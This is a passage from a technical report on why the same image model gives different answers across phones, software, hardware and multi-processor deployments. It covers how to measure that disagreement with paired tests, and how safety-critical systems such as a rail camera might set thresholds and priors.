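Each drop in accuracy is only the minimum share of images whose answers changed, so even the move to 16-bit numbers may have changed some answers.

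The effects also depend on the task. Changing the decoder barely lowered the accuracy of Faster R-CNN, a system that finds and outlines objects. But when Faster R-CNN used a ResNet-50, all the changes together lowered its mean average precision, a standard score for object detection, by 10.67 points. Part of the drop came from a difference in whether 1 was added when calculating the edges of the outline.

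Resizing does more damage when it changes an object's proportions. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested models that measure a fetus's head on images from a low-cost handheld ultrasound probe. One program stretched each image to fit the model's input, while another kept the proportions and filled the remaining space with a border (letterboxing). With the same images and the same five trained models, the average error was 49.45 mm with stretching and 16.59 mm with letterboxing.

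Stretching squashed the head along one axis, which made the fitted ellipse, and therefore every measurement, too small. It also made the results depend more on the training run. The standard deviation of the average error across the five models was 12.03 mm after stretching, compared with 0.57 mm after letterboxing. Even with the best preparation, the error on the handheld probe was 6.9 times as large as on hospital images.

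### Training a model to tolerate small differences

Stability training teaches a model to treat two versions of a picture alike. Cidon and colleagues fine-tuned MobileNetV2 on the Samsung photographs and paired each with a second version. Training then minimised:

total loss = classification loss + α × difference between the two versions

The classification loss measures errors on the original picture, and α sets how much the difference matters. The researchers measured this difference between either the network's internal representations or its output probabilities. The table shows the share of images that the model got right on one phone, the Samsung or the iPhone, and wrong on the other.

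| Second version of each Samsung photograph | Comparing representations | Comparing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% | 6.62% |
| iPhone photograph of the same picture | 3.91% | 6.32% |
| One of ten iPhone photographs of the same class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| Simulated changes of colour, contrast and compression | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| Random noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |

The best result required an iPhone copy of every training picture, which is unrealistic for an app that must run on thousands of phone models. Using ten iPhone photographs per class worked almost as well. Simulated changes required no new photographs and still gave 4.52%.

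According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuning reduced disagreement by 75%. The drop from 7.22% to 3.91% is a reduction of only 46%, so the 75% is probably measured from the model before any fine-tuning. If so, ordinary fine-tuning on photographs of the five classes accounts for more of the improvement than stability training does.

*SysNoise* similarly proposes handling software differences by picking the decoder or resizing method at random during training. A ResNet-50 trained only with Pillow's bilinear resizing scored between 72.1% and 76.6% across six resizing methods. With random choice during training, the range was 75.8% to 76.4%. The change lowered the score with Pillow's bilinear resizing by less than half a point and raised the score with the worst method by more than three points.

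Adapting the model during use made switching decoders more harmful. With TENT, which updates a deployed model to make its predictions more confident, ResNet-50's average loss from the switch rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points. The pixel changes are probably too small to justify the adaptation. In Nado and colleagues' tests, batch statistics similarly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

A product can also use the model's top few answers instead of only the first. When Cidon and colleagues counted a result as right if the correct answer was among the top three, disagreement fell by about 30%. That could suit a photo search, where a user can pick from several suggestions, but not a system that has to act on a single answer.

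### Faults in converting a model

A model trained in one machine-learning library often has to run in another, for example because a phone supports only a lightweight one. In *A Differential Testing Framework to Evaluate Image Recognition Model Robustness*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) present DeltaNN, a tool for testing how converting a model between libraries affects its outputs. They converted three image classifiers between PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite in every direction, using ONNX, a common exchange format, as the intermediate step. Of the 36 conversions, 11 crashed.

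Some conversions completed but produced a model that gave different answers, which is worse than a crash. The first version of the paper, from June 2023, reports that up to 72% of the labels changed. The March 2024 revision raises the maximum to 100%, for the classifier ResNet101 converted from TensorFlow Lite to Keras.

Louloudakis and colleagues traced the fault to weights that the conversion tools had altered. When they restored the original weights, the differences disappeared. A badly converted model is therefore a different model, and its learned associations may have changed. In the phone experiments, by contrast, every device used the same weights.

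The same study tested changes that affect only how a machine carries out the calculations. The researchers compiled the models at three levels of optimisation and ran them on graphics processors ranging from a mobile chip to a server card. The highest level allows "fast math", which saves time by breaking the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic. None of these changes altered any labels. Rounding is therefore a very different risk from a conversion fault. A developer who compares a few dozen labels from before and after a conversion should notice a fault that changes most of them.

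Downloading a model of the same name from each library is not equivalent to converting one model between them. The PyTorch version of ResNet101 was 81.9% accurate on ImageNet and the Keras version was 76.4% accurate, because each library's developers had trained their own model.

### Why the order of additions changes a result

As in the test with the Feynman request, rounding after each addition makes the total depend on the order. How large the numbers must be before this happens depends on their format. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps 11 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but only the even ones from there to 4,096. Adding 2,048, 1 and 1 therefore gives two different answers:

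1. (2,048 + 1) + 1: the first sum, 2,049, doesn't fit and rounds to 2,048. Adding the second 1 gives 2,048 again.
2. 2,048 + (1 + 1): the first sum is 2, which fits, and the total is 2,050.

With 32-bit numbers, the same problem begins at about 16.8 million instead of 2,048. Higher precision makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) describes a compromise from work on language models that stores numbers in a 16-bit format and calculates with 32 bits.

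Processors add numbers in whatever order is fastest. One that handles four numbers at a time keeps four running totals and combines them at the end, while one that handles eight keeps eight totals and rounds at different points. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) found that how many numbers a processor handles at a time largely determined which ordinary processors gave the same results. Nine families of Intel and AMD processors gave five different results for the same model and image with two cores each, but three with 16 or more, because each core's share of the work became too small for the instructions that handle the most numbers at a time.

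Graphics processors add another source of variation. Image networks rely on convolution, an operation that slides a small filter across the picture. The software can calculate it by several methods that are equivalent in theory but round differently. It times each method once and picks the fastest, so a brief delay elsewhere in the machine can change which one it picks. One Nvidia P100 produced four different results in 33 runs of the same model on the same image.

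Across 75 machines, a single image and model gave up to 26 different sets of output probabilities, but the label rarely changed. In one example from Schlögl and colleagues, the model labeled an image "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD one. The researchers then searched for an image on the boundary between two classes to get different labels. For that image, the Intel processors gave "Shirt" at 0.50000011 and the AMD processor gave "Coat" at 0.49999996. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes similar images, made specially so that a network might label them "cat" with Intel's math library and "dog" with Nvidia's.

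Some machines do produce identical outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a language model run ten times on each of seven types of graphics processor showed no variation within any type. Outputs from Nvidia's H100 and H200, which share a design, were also identical bit for bit, but outputs from processors of different designs were not.

A model that uses integers can still give different outputs on different devices, even though adding integers is exact in any order. *MLVC* (2026), a study of video compression, tested a very simple 8-bit model on various devices and found that no two graphics processors or neural processing units gave identical outputs. The software still had to convert between floating-point numbers and integers, and devices can round differently when they do this. For example, 2.5 becomes 2 under one common rule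 and 3 under another. The most consistent results came from 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary processors.

Outputs can also differ across hardware because of software faults rather than rounding. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the outputs of 87,840 small test models that ran on every platform in the study and found discrepancies in 0.4% of them on Intel's platform. One operation there appeared to give wrong results under a particular setting.

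### A medical image on one processor and on several

Large models often run on several graphics processors, which split the calculations and combine the partial results. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such systems with a single processor running the same weights. In one test, the single processor labelled an abdominal CT scan correctly, but a two-processor system labelled the same image a chest X-ray.

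The researchers deliberately searched for such cases. Their program started with a medical image and changed each pixel by at most 0.03, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. It searched for a version that the single processor still classified correctly but the distributed system got wrong. Both systems received the same altered image. The table gives the share of images for which the search succeeded, across two and four processors and all the serving software that each model supported.

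| Model | Type | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Image classifier | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| RCLIP | Medical image model | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| BLIP2 | Vision-language model | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Vision-language model | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Vision-language model | 0.33 | 0.85 |

A rate of 0.98 means that, for 98% of the images, the program could find a small alteration that exposed a difference. It is not the share of ordinary scans that get a different answer when a hospital adds a processor, and the study gives no rate for unaltered images. In the tests by Cidon, Louloudakis and Schlögl and their colleagues, changing only the hardware rarely or never changed the label of an ordinary picture.

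The highest rates may also have causes other than the order of additions. The search is designed to lower the error on the single processor while raising it on the distributed system. If the two differed only by tiny rounding errors, these goals would almost cancel out, leaving little to guide the search. Yet with the serving software vLLM on two processors, it succeeded for 98% of BLIP2's images after about 17 steps on average. Serving software can also use different number formats and different versions of whole operations, which would produce larger differences.

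Wang and colleagues measured disagreement without a search, but for a language model answering text-only medical questions. When the model ran on two processors instead of one, its output changed for 24.85% to 45.82% of the questions, depending on the question set. A written answer can diverge at any word, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a scan would get a different label.

To reduce the differences, the researchers compared the two systems layer by layer to find where the gap suddenly grew. For example, a layer that raised the largest average gap so far from 0.002 to 0.006 had increased it by 200%. They then ran only the 5% of layers with the largest increases at higher precision, such as 32 bits. Across 16 combinations of model and software on two processors, the average success rate of the search fell from 0.56 to 0.21.

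The remedy worked almost completely for ResNet-18 and RCLIP, whose rates fell to 0.01 or less. For Qwen2.5-VL on vLLM, the rate fell only from 0.93 to 0.86, so most of the difference there must have had a cause that higher precision in those layers did not correct.

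## How disagreement between deployments is measured

A tester can measure how often two deployments disagree by running the same stored images through both and comparing the outputs image by image. This is called a paired test. Comparing each deployment's results on its own recent images gives much weaker evidence, because the images differ as well as the deployments.

### The paired replay test

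The test has four steps:

1. Store a set of images with the side information that came with each one. Record each deployment's model version, stored statistics, software, hardware and decision rule.
2. Run each deployment on the whole set at least twice without changing anything. If a system adapts to the images it processes, restore its original state before each run.
3. Save the scores and the final output for every image, as well as the totals.
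4. Compare the two deployments image by image. Then check whether they disagree more than repeated runs of one deployment do.

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and varied how the software ran them, while keeping the weights and inputs the same. When they repeated a run under identical settings, the scores matched to the last bit on every configuration they checked, so any other difference had to come from the setting they had changed. They did not test images.

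Other systems vary more between identical runs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, gave a language model 25,282 test questions and then ran the same command again. On 1.31% of the questions, the model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When they moved the model to another type of graphics processor, this happened on 2.73% of the questions. Without the rerun, they could have blamed the new processor for all of these changes.

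A test that replays stored image files leaves out the camera and its image processing, so it would miss most of the disagreement found between phones when they took live photographs.

### Three measures of disagreement

The disagreement rate is the simplest measure:

disagreement rate = images with different final outputs / all images

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) uses the same formula to compare successive versions of a model. The rate counts only changes in the final output. Two other measures capture changes in the scores that determine that output.

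The total variation distance compares the probabilities p and q that two deployments give to the same classes:

total variation distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

The sum runs over all classes. It is halved because any probability that one class loses goes to another, so the sum counts it twice. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no class has a nonzero probability in both deployments.

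The largest score change is the biggest difference between deployments in the score of any single class. The table gives an invented example for one wildlife photograph.

| Class | Deployment A | Deployment B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Wolf | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Cat | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both deployments output "fox", so their labels agree. The total variation distance is half of 0.30, or 0.15, and the largest score change is 0.10. If the system sends an alert when the probability of a fox is at least 0.45, only deployment A sends one.

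Kasa and colleagues found that switching their classifiers from 32-bit numbers to a coarser 16-bit format changed 3.1% of the decisions that depended on a threshold, a larger share than for the labels. It also changed 12.7% of the membership of the top 1% in a ranking by score. Tests of a search engine, or of a screening programme that ranks its cases, should therefore compare scores and actions as well as labels.

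### Why accuracy is not enough

Two systems that each get 10% of images wrong can disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of them. If they make the same errors on the same images, they never disagree. If their errors fall on entirely different images, one system is right wherever the other is wrong, so they disagree on 10% + 10% = 20%. For error rates e₁ and e₂ that add up to no more than 100%, the limits are:

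|e₁ − e₂| ≤ disagreement rate ≤ e₁ + e₂

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) gives the upper limit on disagreement between two models and concludes that, in general, disagreement cannot be inferred from accuracy. For example, two models with accuracies of 90% and 91% can disagree on 1% to 19% of images.

Because the possible range of disagreement depends on the error rates, some researchers rescale the disagreement rate to show where it falls within that range. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes several such corrections. Two systems with 10% errors that disagree on 8% of images are 40% of the way from the minimum to the maximum. Two systems with 30% errors that also disagree on 8% are only 13% of the way, so their errors overlap much more. The rescaled figure is useful for comparing models, but the plain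 rate is more relevant to a patient because it is the chance that the choice of deployment changes the answer.

When positive cases are rare, two systems can agree often by chance. If each flags a random 1% of mammograms, they will agree on about 98% of them, because both leave most unflagged. But they will both flag only about 1 in 200 of the mammograms that at least one of them flags. Testers should therefore also report agreement among the images that at least one system flags.

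### When the leading class can change

If no score moves by more than an amount ε between two deployments, the leading class can change only when the decision margin is at most 2ε. Let a be the leading class's score in the first deployment and b the score of any other class:

1. In the second deployment, the first class scores at least a − ε.
2. The other class scores at most b + ε.
3. The gap between them is therefore at least (a − b) − 2ε.
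4. If a − b is greater than 2ε, this gap is above 0 and the first class still leads.

Suppose a model's two highest scores for an image are 3.0 and 2.5, a margin of 0.5, and each score can differ by up to ε between deployments. If ε is 0.2, the worst case is 2.8 against 2.7, and the answer stays the same. If ε is 0.3, the worst case is 2.7 against 2.8, which changes the answer. Other shifts might not change it, since both scores could rise by 0.3 and leave the margin at 0.5. When a system compares a single score with a threshold, the decision can change only if the score is within ε of the threshold.

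Kasa and colleagues checked 375 label changes caused by a different batch size, and all of them satisfied a version of this condition for probabilities. Kalita and Singh (2026) point out in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that the mathematics guarantees this result when the movement and the label change come from the same pair of outputs. The check is therefore not independent evidence for the condition, and a violation would only reveal a fault in the test software.

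To predict which new images will keep their labels, a tester has to estimate from other images how far the scores will move. Kalita and Singh did this for image classifiers, using six mild alterations such as a slight rotation, blur or JPEG compression. For each calibration image, they recorded the largest movement in the scores, measured across all classes together, and converted it into the margin needed to rule out a label change. They then used a high value from these results as the required margin for new images. With 199 calibration images and an accepted risk of 5%, for example, the required margin is the 190th smallest value. The chance that a new image has a margin above this value and still changes its label is at most 5%.

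The limit held in all 84 runs, and the method needs no labels. A tester could apply it to two deployments by measuring the difference between their scores instead of the effect of the alterations. However, the guarantee holds only if new images come from the same population as the calibration images, so it may fail after a change of camera.

A stable answer can still be wrong. Kalita and Singh found that, on ordinary images, the model's confidence was better at detecting errors than checking whether its label stayed the same when the image was altered. Agreement between two deployments of one model is likewise weak evidence that their shared answer is right.

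### Changed input or changed execution

Kasa and colleagues divide the causes of disagreement into changes to the represented input (the numbers the model receives) and changes to how the calculation is carried out. Their main example of a changed input is padding, the filler that software adds to make texts equally long. In some of their models, filler at the start moved the real words to later positions. These models use a different set of learned numbers for each position, so the same text gave them a different input.

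Changing the amount of filler altered 35,591 of 176,778 labels (20.1%) in these models, but none of 176,778 in models with the filler at the end. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size, which affects execution, altered none of 226,104 labels.

The two kinds of change also affected different texts. When the raw scores of the top two classes differed by at least 4, changing the filler still altered 363 of 120,751 labels. Changing the number format, or moving to an ordinary processor with 8-bit numbers, altered no labels at such wide margins in 3.65 million comparisons. Disagreement at wide margins therefore suggests that the input has changed.

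Differences in decoding and resizing change the input a vision model receives, while a different processor changes only how the computation is executed. The percentages measured on text don't apply to images, but a tester can separate the same two causes by comparing the pixel arrays just before they enter the model. If the arrays match and the deployments still disagree on images where the top score is far ahead of the second, the tester should next check whether a faulty conversion has altered the weights.

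### Swapping one component at a time

A tester who finds disagreement can swap one component at a time to look for its source. In an illustrative test on 1,000 stored images, the new deployment has a different decoder and different weights. The tester runs all four combinations of decoder and weights and compares each with the old deployment.

| Decoder | Weights | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0 |
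| New | Old | 6 |
| Old | New | 40 |
| New | New | 43 |

The effects don't add up to 46, because an image counts only once even if either change alone would alter its label. One change can also cancel the other. In other cases, the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. For example, if the margin is 0.5 and each change narrows it by 0.3, the label changes only when both are applied.

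The decoder adds six changed labels with the old weights and three with the new ones, so its share of the disagreement depends on the weights, and a tester should report both figures. With five components, testing each one and each pair takes 15 runs in addition to the original, compared with 31 for every possible combination.

*SysNoise* gives a real example of effects that don't add. Converting a ResNet-50 classifier to 8-bit integers lowered its accuracy by 0.06 percentage points when nothing else changed, but by 1.09 points after other parts of the system had already changed. This is probably because the earlier changes had narrowed many margins, so a small rounding error was enough to change the answer.

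Score changes can help identify the cause of a disagreement even when too few labels change to identify it. Kasa and colleagues moved classifiers from a graphics processor using 32-bit numbers to an ordinary processor using 8-bit integers, which changed 1.49% of labels on average. In a separate test of one type of classifier, changing only the processor altered none of 128 labels, and changing only the number format on the ordinary processor altered one. Those counts are too small to distinguish the two causes, but the largest score change was 0.0018 for the processor and 0.585 for the number format, which is much stronger evidence that the number format was the main cause.

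A test also needs a control known to produce disagreement, such as a deliberately wrong resizing method. If the control shows no disagreement, the test may be reading the same stored output for both deployments. The predictions must also remain accurate and varied. When Kasa and colleagues tried one remedy for the padding problem, disagreement nearly vanished, but five of the 15 models began giving the same answer to every text.

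### Exchanging the location or the text

To test the effect of side information, the tester keeps the pixel array the same and swaps the location, patient notes or prompt between deployments. If two wildlife apps name the same toad differently, for example, the tester can send the first app the photograph with the second app's location. If the first app then gives the second app's answer, the location is enough to explain the disagreement on that photograph. The tester can also remove the location to see whether the answer changes.

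Exchanging the text given to a vision-language model works the same way, with each combination of image and text repeated several times to account for random sampling. It also helps to keep the text the same and exchange the images. If the answers hardly change, the model may be relying on the text and ignoring the images.

If a system's output for an image depends on the other images in the batch, the tester has to keep those images the same too, or swap them in a separate test.

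### Corrected and broken answers

The disagreement rate doesn't show which deployment is better. If the correct labels are known, a tester can sort the changed answers into those that went from wrong to right, from right to wrong (called negative flips when the change is a model update), and from one wrong answer to another.

In the illustrative test, the old deployment classified 900 of the 1,000 images correctly. Of the 43 labels that changed, the new deployment corrected 12 and broke 28, while three went from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy fell from 90% to 88.4%. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, shows whether chance could explain the fall. It ignores every image that both deployments got right or both got wrong, and uses only the number of broken answers, b, and corrected answers, c:

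test statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two deployments are equally accurate, an image that only one of them classifies correctly is equally likely to be classified correctly by either. McNemar's statistic then exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For counts of 28 and 12 such images, it is (28 − 12)²/(28 + 12) = 6.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version of the test that checks only whether the new system is worse. If the new deployment broke 28 answers and corrected 12, the relevant probability is that of getting at least 28 heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 0.8%. If it broke 22 and corrected 18, the probability would be about 32%, which is no good reason to think the new deployment is worse.

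Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of 1,000 images, a fall of 1.6 points would be only about 1.2 times the standard error, which could easily be due to chance. In the paired test, the same fall is about 2.5 times the standard error, because images on which both deployments did equally well no longer add noise.

In Kübler and colleagues' tests, a high rate of changed marks didn't necessarily mean lower accuracy. One 8-bit version of a language model changed the mark on 8.71% of questions without any sign of being worse. Another changed 9.03% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, a decline that the test clearly showed was real.

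The mammography update shows why the test should be run separately for each kind of case. Among cancers found at screening, 58 got the top score only from the new version of Transpara and 11 only from the old one. If both versions were equally likely to give the top score, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million. Among interval cancers, the counts were 23 and 24, so there was no sign that either version was better. Examinations without a known cancer also need a separate count, since more of them got the top score after the update.

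Nor does a balanced result mean that the deployments are interchangeable, since they may still disagree on many images.

### What a clean result proves

If two deployments agree on all 300 images in a test, their true disagreement rate could still be about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of finding no disagreement in 300 independent images is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The 95% upper limit is therefore just under 1%. A useful approximation for n images without any disagreement is:

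95% upper limit ≈ 3 / n

A test of 300 images that finds no disagreements is still consistent with a disagreement rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a hospital that processes 100,000 scans a year might get different answers on about 1,000 of them. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 images without a disagreement.

This limit is valid only if the test images are drawn at random from the images that the deployments will process. Three hundred consecutive frames of one video don't count as 300 independent images. The limit also applies only to the settings tested, so it may not hold for a later software release or a busier server.

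Testers can find more disagreements per image by choosing cases with narrow margins. Kübler and colleagues did something similar with 12,032 language-model questions. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and found 5,604 questions on which its mark never changed. Removing these almost halved the test but kept 89% of the questions whose mark changed in one 8-bit version. Testing only the remaining cases is an efficient way to compare accuracy, but the disagreement rate is higher on them than on ordinary cases.

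### Why rare hazards need their own samples

A representative sample may contain no examples of the most important hazard. If one road picture in 1,000 shows a child partly hidden behind a parked car, a random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one. Two driving systems could disagree on every such picture and still pass the test, because their overall disagreement rate would be only 0.1%.

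To get the same 1% limit for the hidden children, the tester needs about 300 independent pictures of them. A random sample would need about 300,000 pictures to include that many, so collecting them separately is more practical. The same applies to an uncommon scanner, a rare disease or patients whose notes and scans point to different diagnoses.

The tester can then combine the results by weighting each group by its share of real use:

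overall disagreement rate = Σ (share of the group × disagreement rate in the group)

Suppose 0.1% of pictures contain a hidden child, and the driving systems disagree on 20% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The overall disagreement rate is then 0.999 × 0.5% + 0.001 × 20%, or about 0.52%. The pictures with a hidden child hardly change the overall rate, so the tester has to report their disagreement rate separately.

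## What may vary in safety-critical use, and how it is controlled

Two deployments can justifiably act differently on the same image if the hazard is more common, or a false alarm more harmful, in one place than in the other. But adjusting for local conditions can cause a deployment to miss a hazard if the assumptions about those conditions are wrong.

Suppose a camera system stops a train when it detects a person on the track. The software crops each image to the possible person, so the background doesn't reveal the location. The systems on two trains receive the same pixel array, which is 50 times as likely to occur when a person is on the track as when no one is. One train is approaching a station, where one image shows a person on the track for every 100 that don't. The other is in a closed tunnel, where the ratio is one to 10,000.

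| Place | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability of a person | Stop threshold of 1% | Stop threshold of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 1 to 100 | 1 to 2 | 33% | Stops | Stops |
| Tunnel | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 200 | 0.5% | Continues | Stops |

### Setting the threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to hit a person than to stop for nothing. Let p be the probability of a person, M the cost of a missed person and S the cost of a needless stop:

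1. If the train continues, the expected cost is p × M.
2. If it stops, the expected cost is (1 − p) × S.
3. Stopping is at least as good if p × M ≥ (1 − p) × S.
4. Rearranging gives p ≥ S / (S + M), which is the threshold.

Setting the threshold at 1% therefore means counting one missed person as being as bad as 99 needless stops, and setting it at 0.1% means counting one as being as bad as 999. A railway may find it easier to debate these numbers than to put a price on a life. In the tunnel, stopping for images with this evidence would mean 200 needless stops for every person found, which is too many at the 1% threshold but acceptable at 0.1%.

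The formula assumes that braking always saves the person. If braking works only half the time, it prevents half as much harm on average, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

A needless stop can also do more harm in some places than in others. A stop in a tunnel can leave passengers in the dark and block the trains behind. If a needless stop there does ten times as much harm as one at the station, a threshold of 0.1% at the station corresponds to about 1% in the tunnel. The tunnel train should then continue, even though the railway puts the same value on a life in both places.

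### Identical behaviour everywhere

The best argument for identical behaviour is that people can predict it. Drivers learn one response, tests at one site help predict behaviour at the others, and a location error can't disable the brake. It may also seem fairer, because given the same evidence, a person in the tunnel gets the same protection as a person at the station.

However, identical behaviour requires the same cutoff for the image evidence everywhere. If a train should stop when the probability of a person on the track reaches 0.1%, the tunnel train should stop when the evidence favours a person by at least 10 to 1. The station train should stop unless the evidence favours an empty track by more than 10 to 1, because the prior probability of a person there is about 1%.

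Responding to an image in the same way everywhere would expose people in different places to very different risks. If both trains used the tunnel's cutoff, the station train would ignore a shape with evidence of 9 to 1 in favor of a person, although the probability of a person would be about 8%. If both used the station's cutoff, the tunnel train would stop for images with about a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing a person.

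### Calibration to each site

If the probabilities are accurate at each site, a threshold based on the harm from each type of error gives the lowest expected harm there. Breast-screening programmes use similar reasoning when they set a separate threshold for each scanner or service.

Calibration depends on a prior that is hard to estimate for a rare hazard. Suppose the railway examines 10,000 independent tunnel images and finds nobody in them. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the same image would give a probability of 1.5%, which is above the 1% threshold, so the train should stop.

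A prior can also become wrong within minutes. If a repair crew enters the tunnel, or passengers walk out of a broken-down train, the prior odds might rise to 1 to 100. The correct probability is then 33%, but the system, still using the old prior, reports 0.5%. A wildlife app with an outdated prior also underestimates the probability of an escaped exotic animal, but the consequences are much less serious.

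### Showing both results

A system could display the image evidence and the context-adjusted probability separately. A controller who had just let a repair crew into the tunnel would see strong evidence of a person next to a low probability, and would know that the prior behind the low figure no longer applied. After an accident, investigators could see whether the camera had missed the person or the prior had outweighed the evidence.

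The brake must still follow a single rule, because a train travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second and nobody has time to compare two figures. Showing both figures suits a radiologist, who can look at the scan again, better than a train driver.

The image-only result is also easy to misread. If people appeared in half of the training images, a well-calibrated network would output 98% when the evidence favoured a person by 50 to 1. A user who saw this next to a local probability of 0.5% could take the 98% as the chance that someone is on the track. Displaying the evidence as a ratio would be clearer. The ratio may still include context if the network can recognise the tunnel from the background, as the pneumonia networks could recognise a hospital from its X-rays.

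For the rail camera, local calibration is the best basis for braking, provided that the railway limits how far the prior can lower the estimated probability that a person is present. The system should store both results for later review. Parts that nobody intended to vary, such as the decoder or the converted weights, should still behave identically. If two trains receive the same pixel array at the same place and time and only one stops, neither the prior nor the costs can justify the difference.

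### Recording every component

The operator's first control is to record all five components for each output, from the pixel array to the decision rule. Without this record, the railway can't tell whether the tunnel train continued because of its location, an old model or a higher threshold.

A hash of the pixel array takes little space and shows whether two inputs differed, but not by how much. The railway should therefore keep the full array, at least for images that scored close to the threshold.

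The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, covers record-keeping in its guidance on predetermined change control plans. In these plans, a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI device and how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new application for each change. In the December 2024 edition, FDA lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including how users will see the version when they review an output. It also recommends that labelling cover the version available to the user, including any site-specific modifications.

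A version number alone may not reflect a new threshold or a corrected list of local species. Even a detailed record leaves out inputs that nobody has thought of, such as the server load that changed the answers about Richard Feynman.

### Testing the installed system

A laboratory copy of a model may run with a different camera, decoder or processor from the copy on the train. Testing the whole installed system, from lens to brake, can reveal stretched images, a faulty conversion or a brake signal that arrives too late. It can't reveal problems that arise only in conditions absent from the test, such as smoke or a dirty lens.

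The FDA recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. It also asks whether the software needs testing together with the equipment that supplies its input or receives its output.

In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a program that analyses photographs of skin lesions was originally tested with one camera. The manufacturer's plan allows other phones and tablets if their cameras meet minimum specifications. The manufacturer tests two more smartphones, finds their performance statistically equivalent to the original and adds them without submitting a new application.

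This test compares overall performance, so all the phones could pass and still produce different results for the same lesion, as the five phones that photographed one screen did for everyday objects. Only a paired test, in which each lesion is photographed with every phone, would show how often a patient's result depends on the phone.

### A silent trial on local cases

In a silent trial on the railway, the camera system would process live images while disconnected from the brake, and engineers would count how often it would have stopped the train. If the rate of needless stops was high, they would find out before anyone was delayed, just as the silent trial in London revealed excessive recall rates before they affected patients.

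A silent trial provides little evidence of how often the system misses people, because 10,000 tunnel images would include only about one person. The railway can test this separately by placing dummies on the track. If the system detects all 300 dummies in independent tests, its miss rate for dummies in similar positions is probably below 1%. It could miss real people more often, because they may crouch, run or stand behind equipment.

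A trial without consequences also can't show how people will respond to the working system. Drivers might watch the track less carefully once they expect the camera to do it.

### Limiting how far a prior can lower a hazard's score

A railway can set a floor for the prior odds of a person on the track:

prior odds used = the larger of the local prior odds and the floor

With a floor of 1 to 1,000 on the prior odds, evidence of 50 to 1 gives a probability of about 5% in the tunnel, and the train stops at either threshold. The station's prior odds stay at 1 to 100 because they are already above the floor. One of the plant-identification systems similarly uses a fixed minimum factor for species without nearby records.

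The floor protects people when the local prior is too low. Even short busy periods can make it too low. If the tunnel is as busy as the station for 2% of the time and the system can't tell when, its average prior is about 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The probability for the example image is then about 1.5%, enough to stop the train at a threshold of 1%. A floor of 1 to 1,000 would match the true average if the tunnel were that busy about 9% of the time. Most closed tunnels are probably busy less often than that, so the railway would be choosing extra caution with this floor.

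The floor causes more needless stops. With the 1% threshold, it lowers the evidence needed to stop the train in the tunnel from about 101 to 1 to about 10 to 1. If the original prior was right, an image with evidence of 20 to 1 has only 1 to 500 odds of showing a person. The train would still stop for such images, making about 500 needless stops per person, although the threshold was meant to allow at most 99.

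A floor does not help if the image evidence is too weak. If someone is mostly hidden behind a pillar and the evidence favors a person being there by only 2 to 1, the probability with the floor is 0.2%. This is below the 1% threshold for stopping, so the train continues.

A floor on the prior also works only if the prior is a separate number, so it can't limit associations inside the model's weights. Developers can look for those associations by testing the model on pictures of hazards in unlikely places, such as people in tunnels.

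A similar limit could apply to patient notes. A hospital could let a patient's history raise the model's odds of a fracture by any amount but lower them by at most a factor of ten. The model would then be less likely to miss a clear broken rib in someone with a long history of lung disease, but doctors would have to review more false alarms.

### Missing or wrong side information

A system needs a rule for missing side information. If software replaces missing coordinates with zeros, it will place the train in the sea off West Africa, where a location model might well assign a very low prior probability to people on railway tracks. An explicit "unknown" value prevents this mistake.

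If the train's position is unknown, the system could use the highest prior on the route. For the example image, this would give a probability of 33%, and the train would stop regardless of its actual position. But with a threshold of 1%, the train would stop for almost every image that wasn't evidence of an empty track. If the position signal often fails, slowing the train until the signal returns may be better.

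Stopping isn't always the safest fallback. If a tunnel is on fire, a system that stops the train whenever it loses track of the train's position could trap the passengers. Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback that suits the place and the emergency, and test it by removing the position signal.

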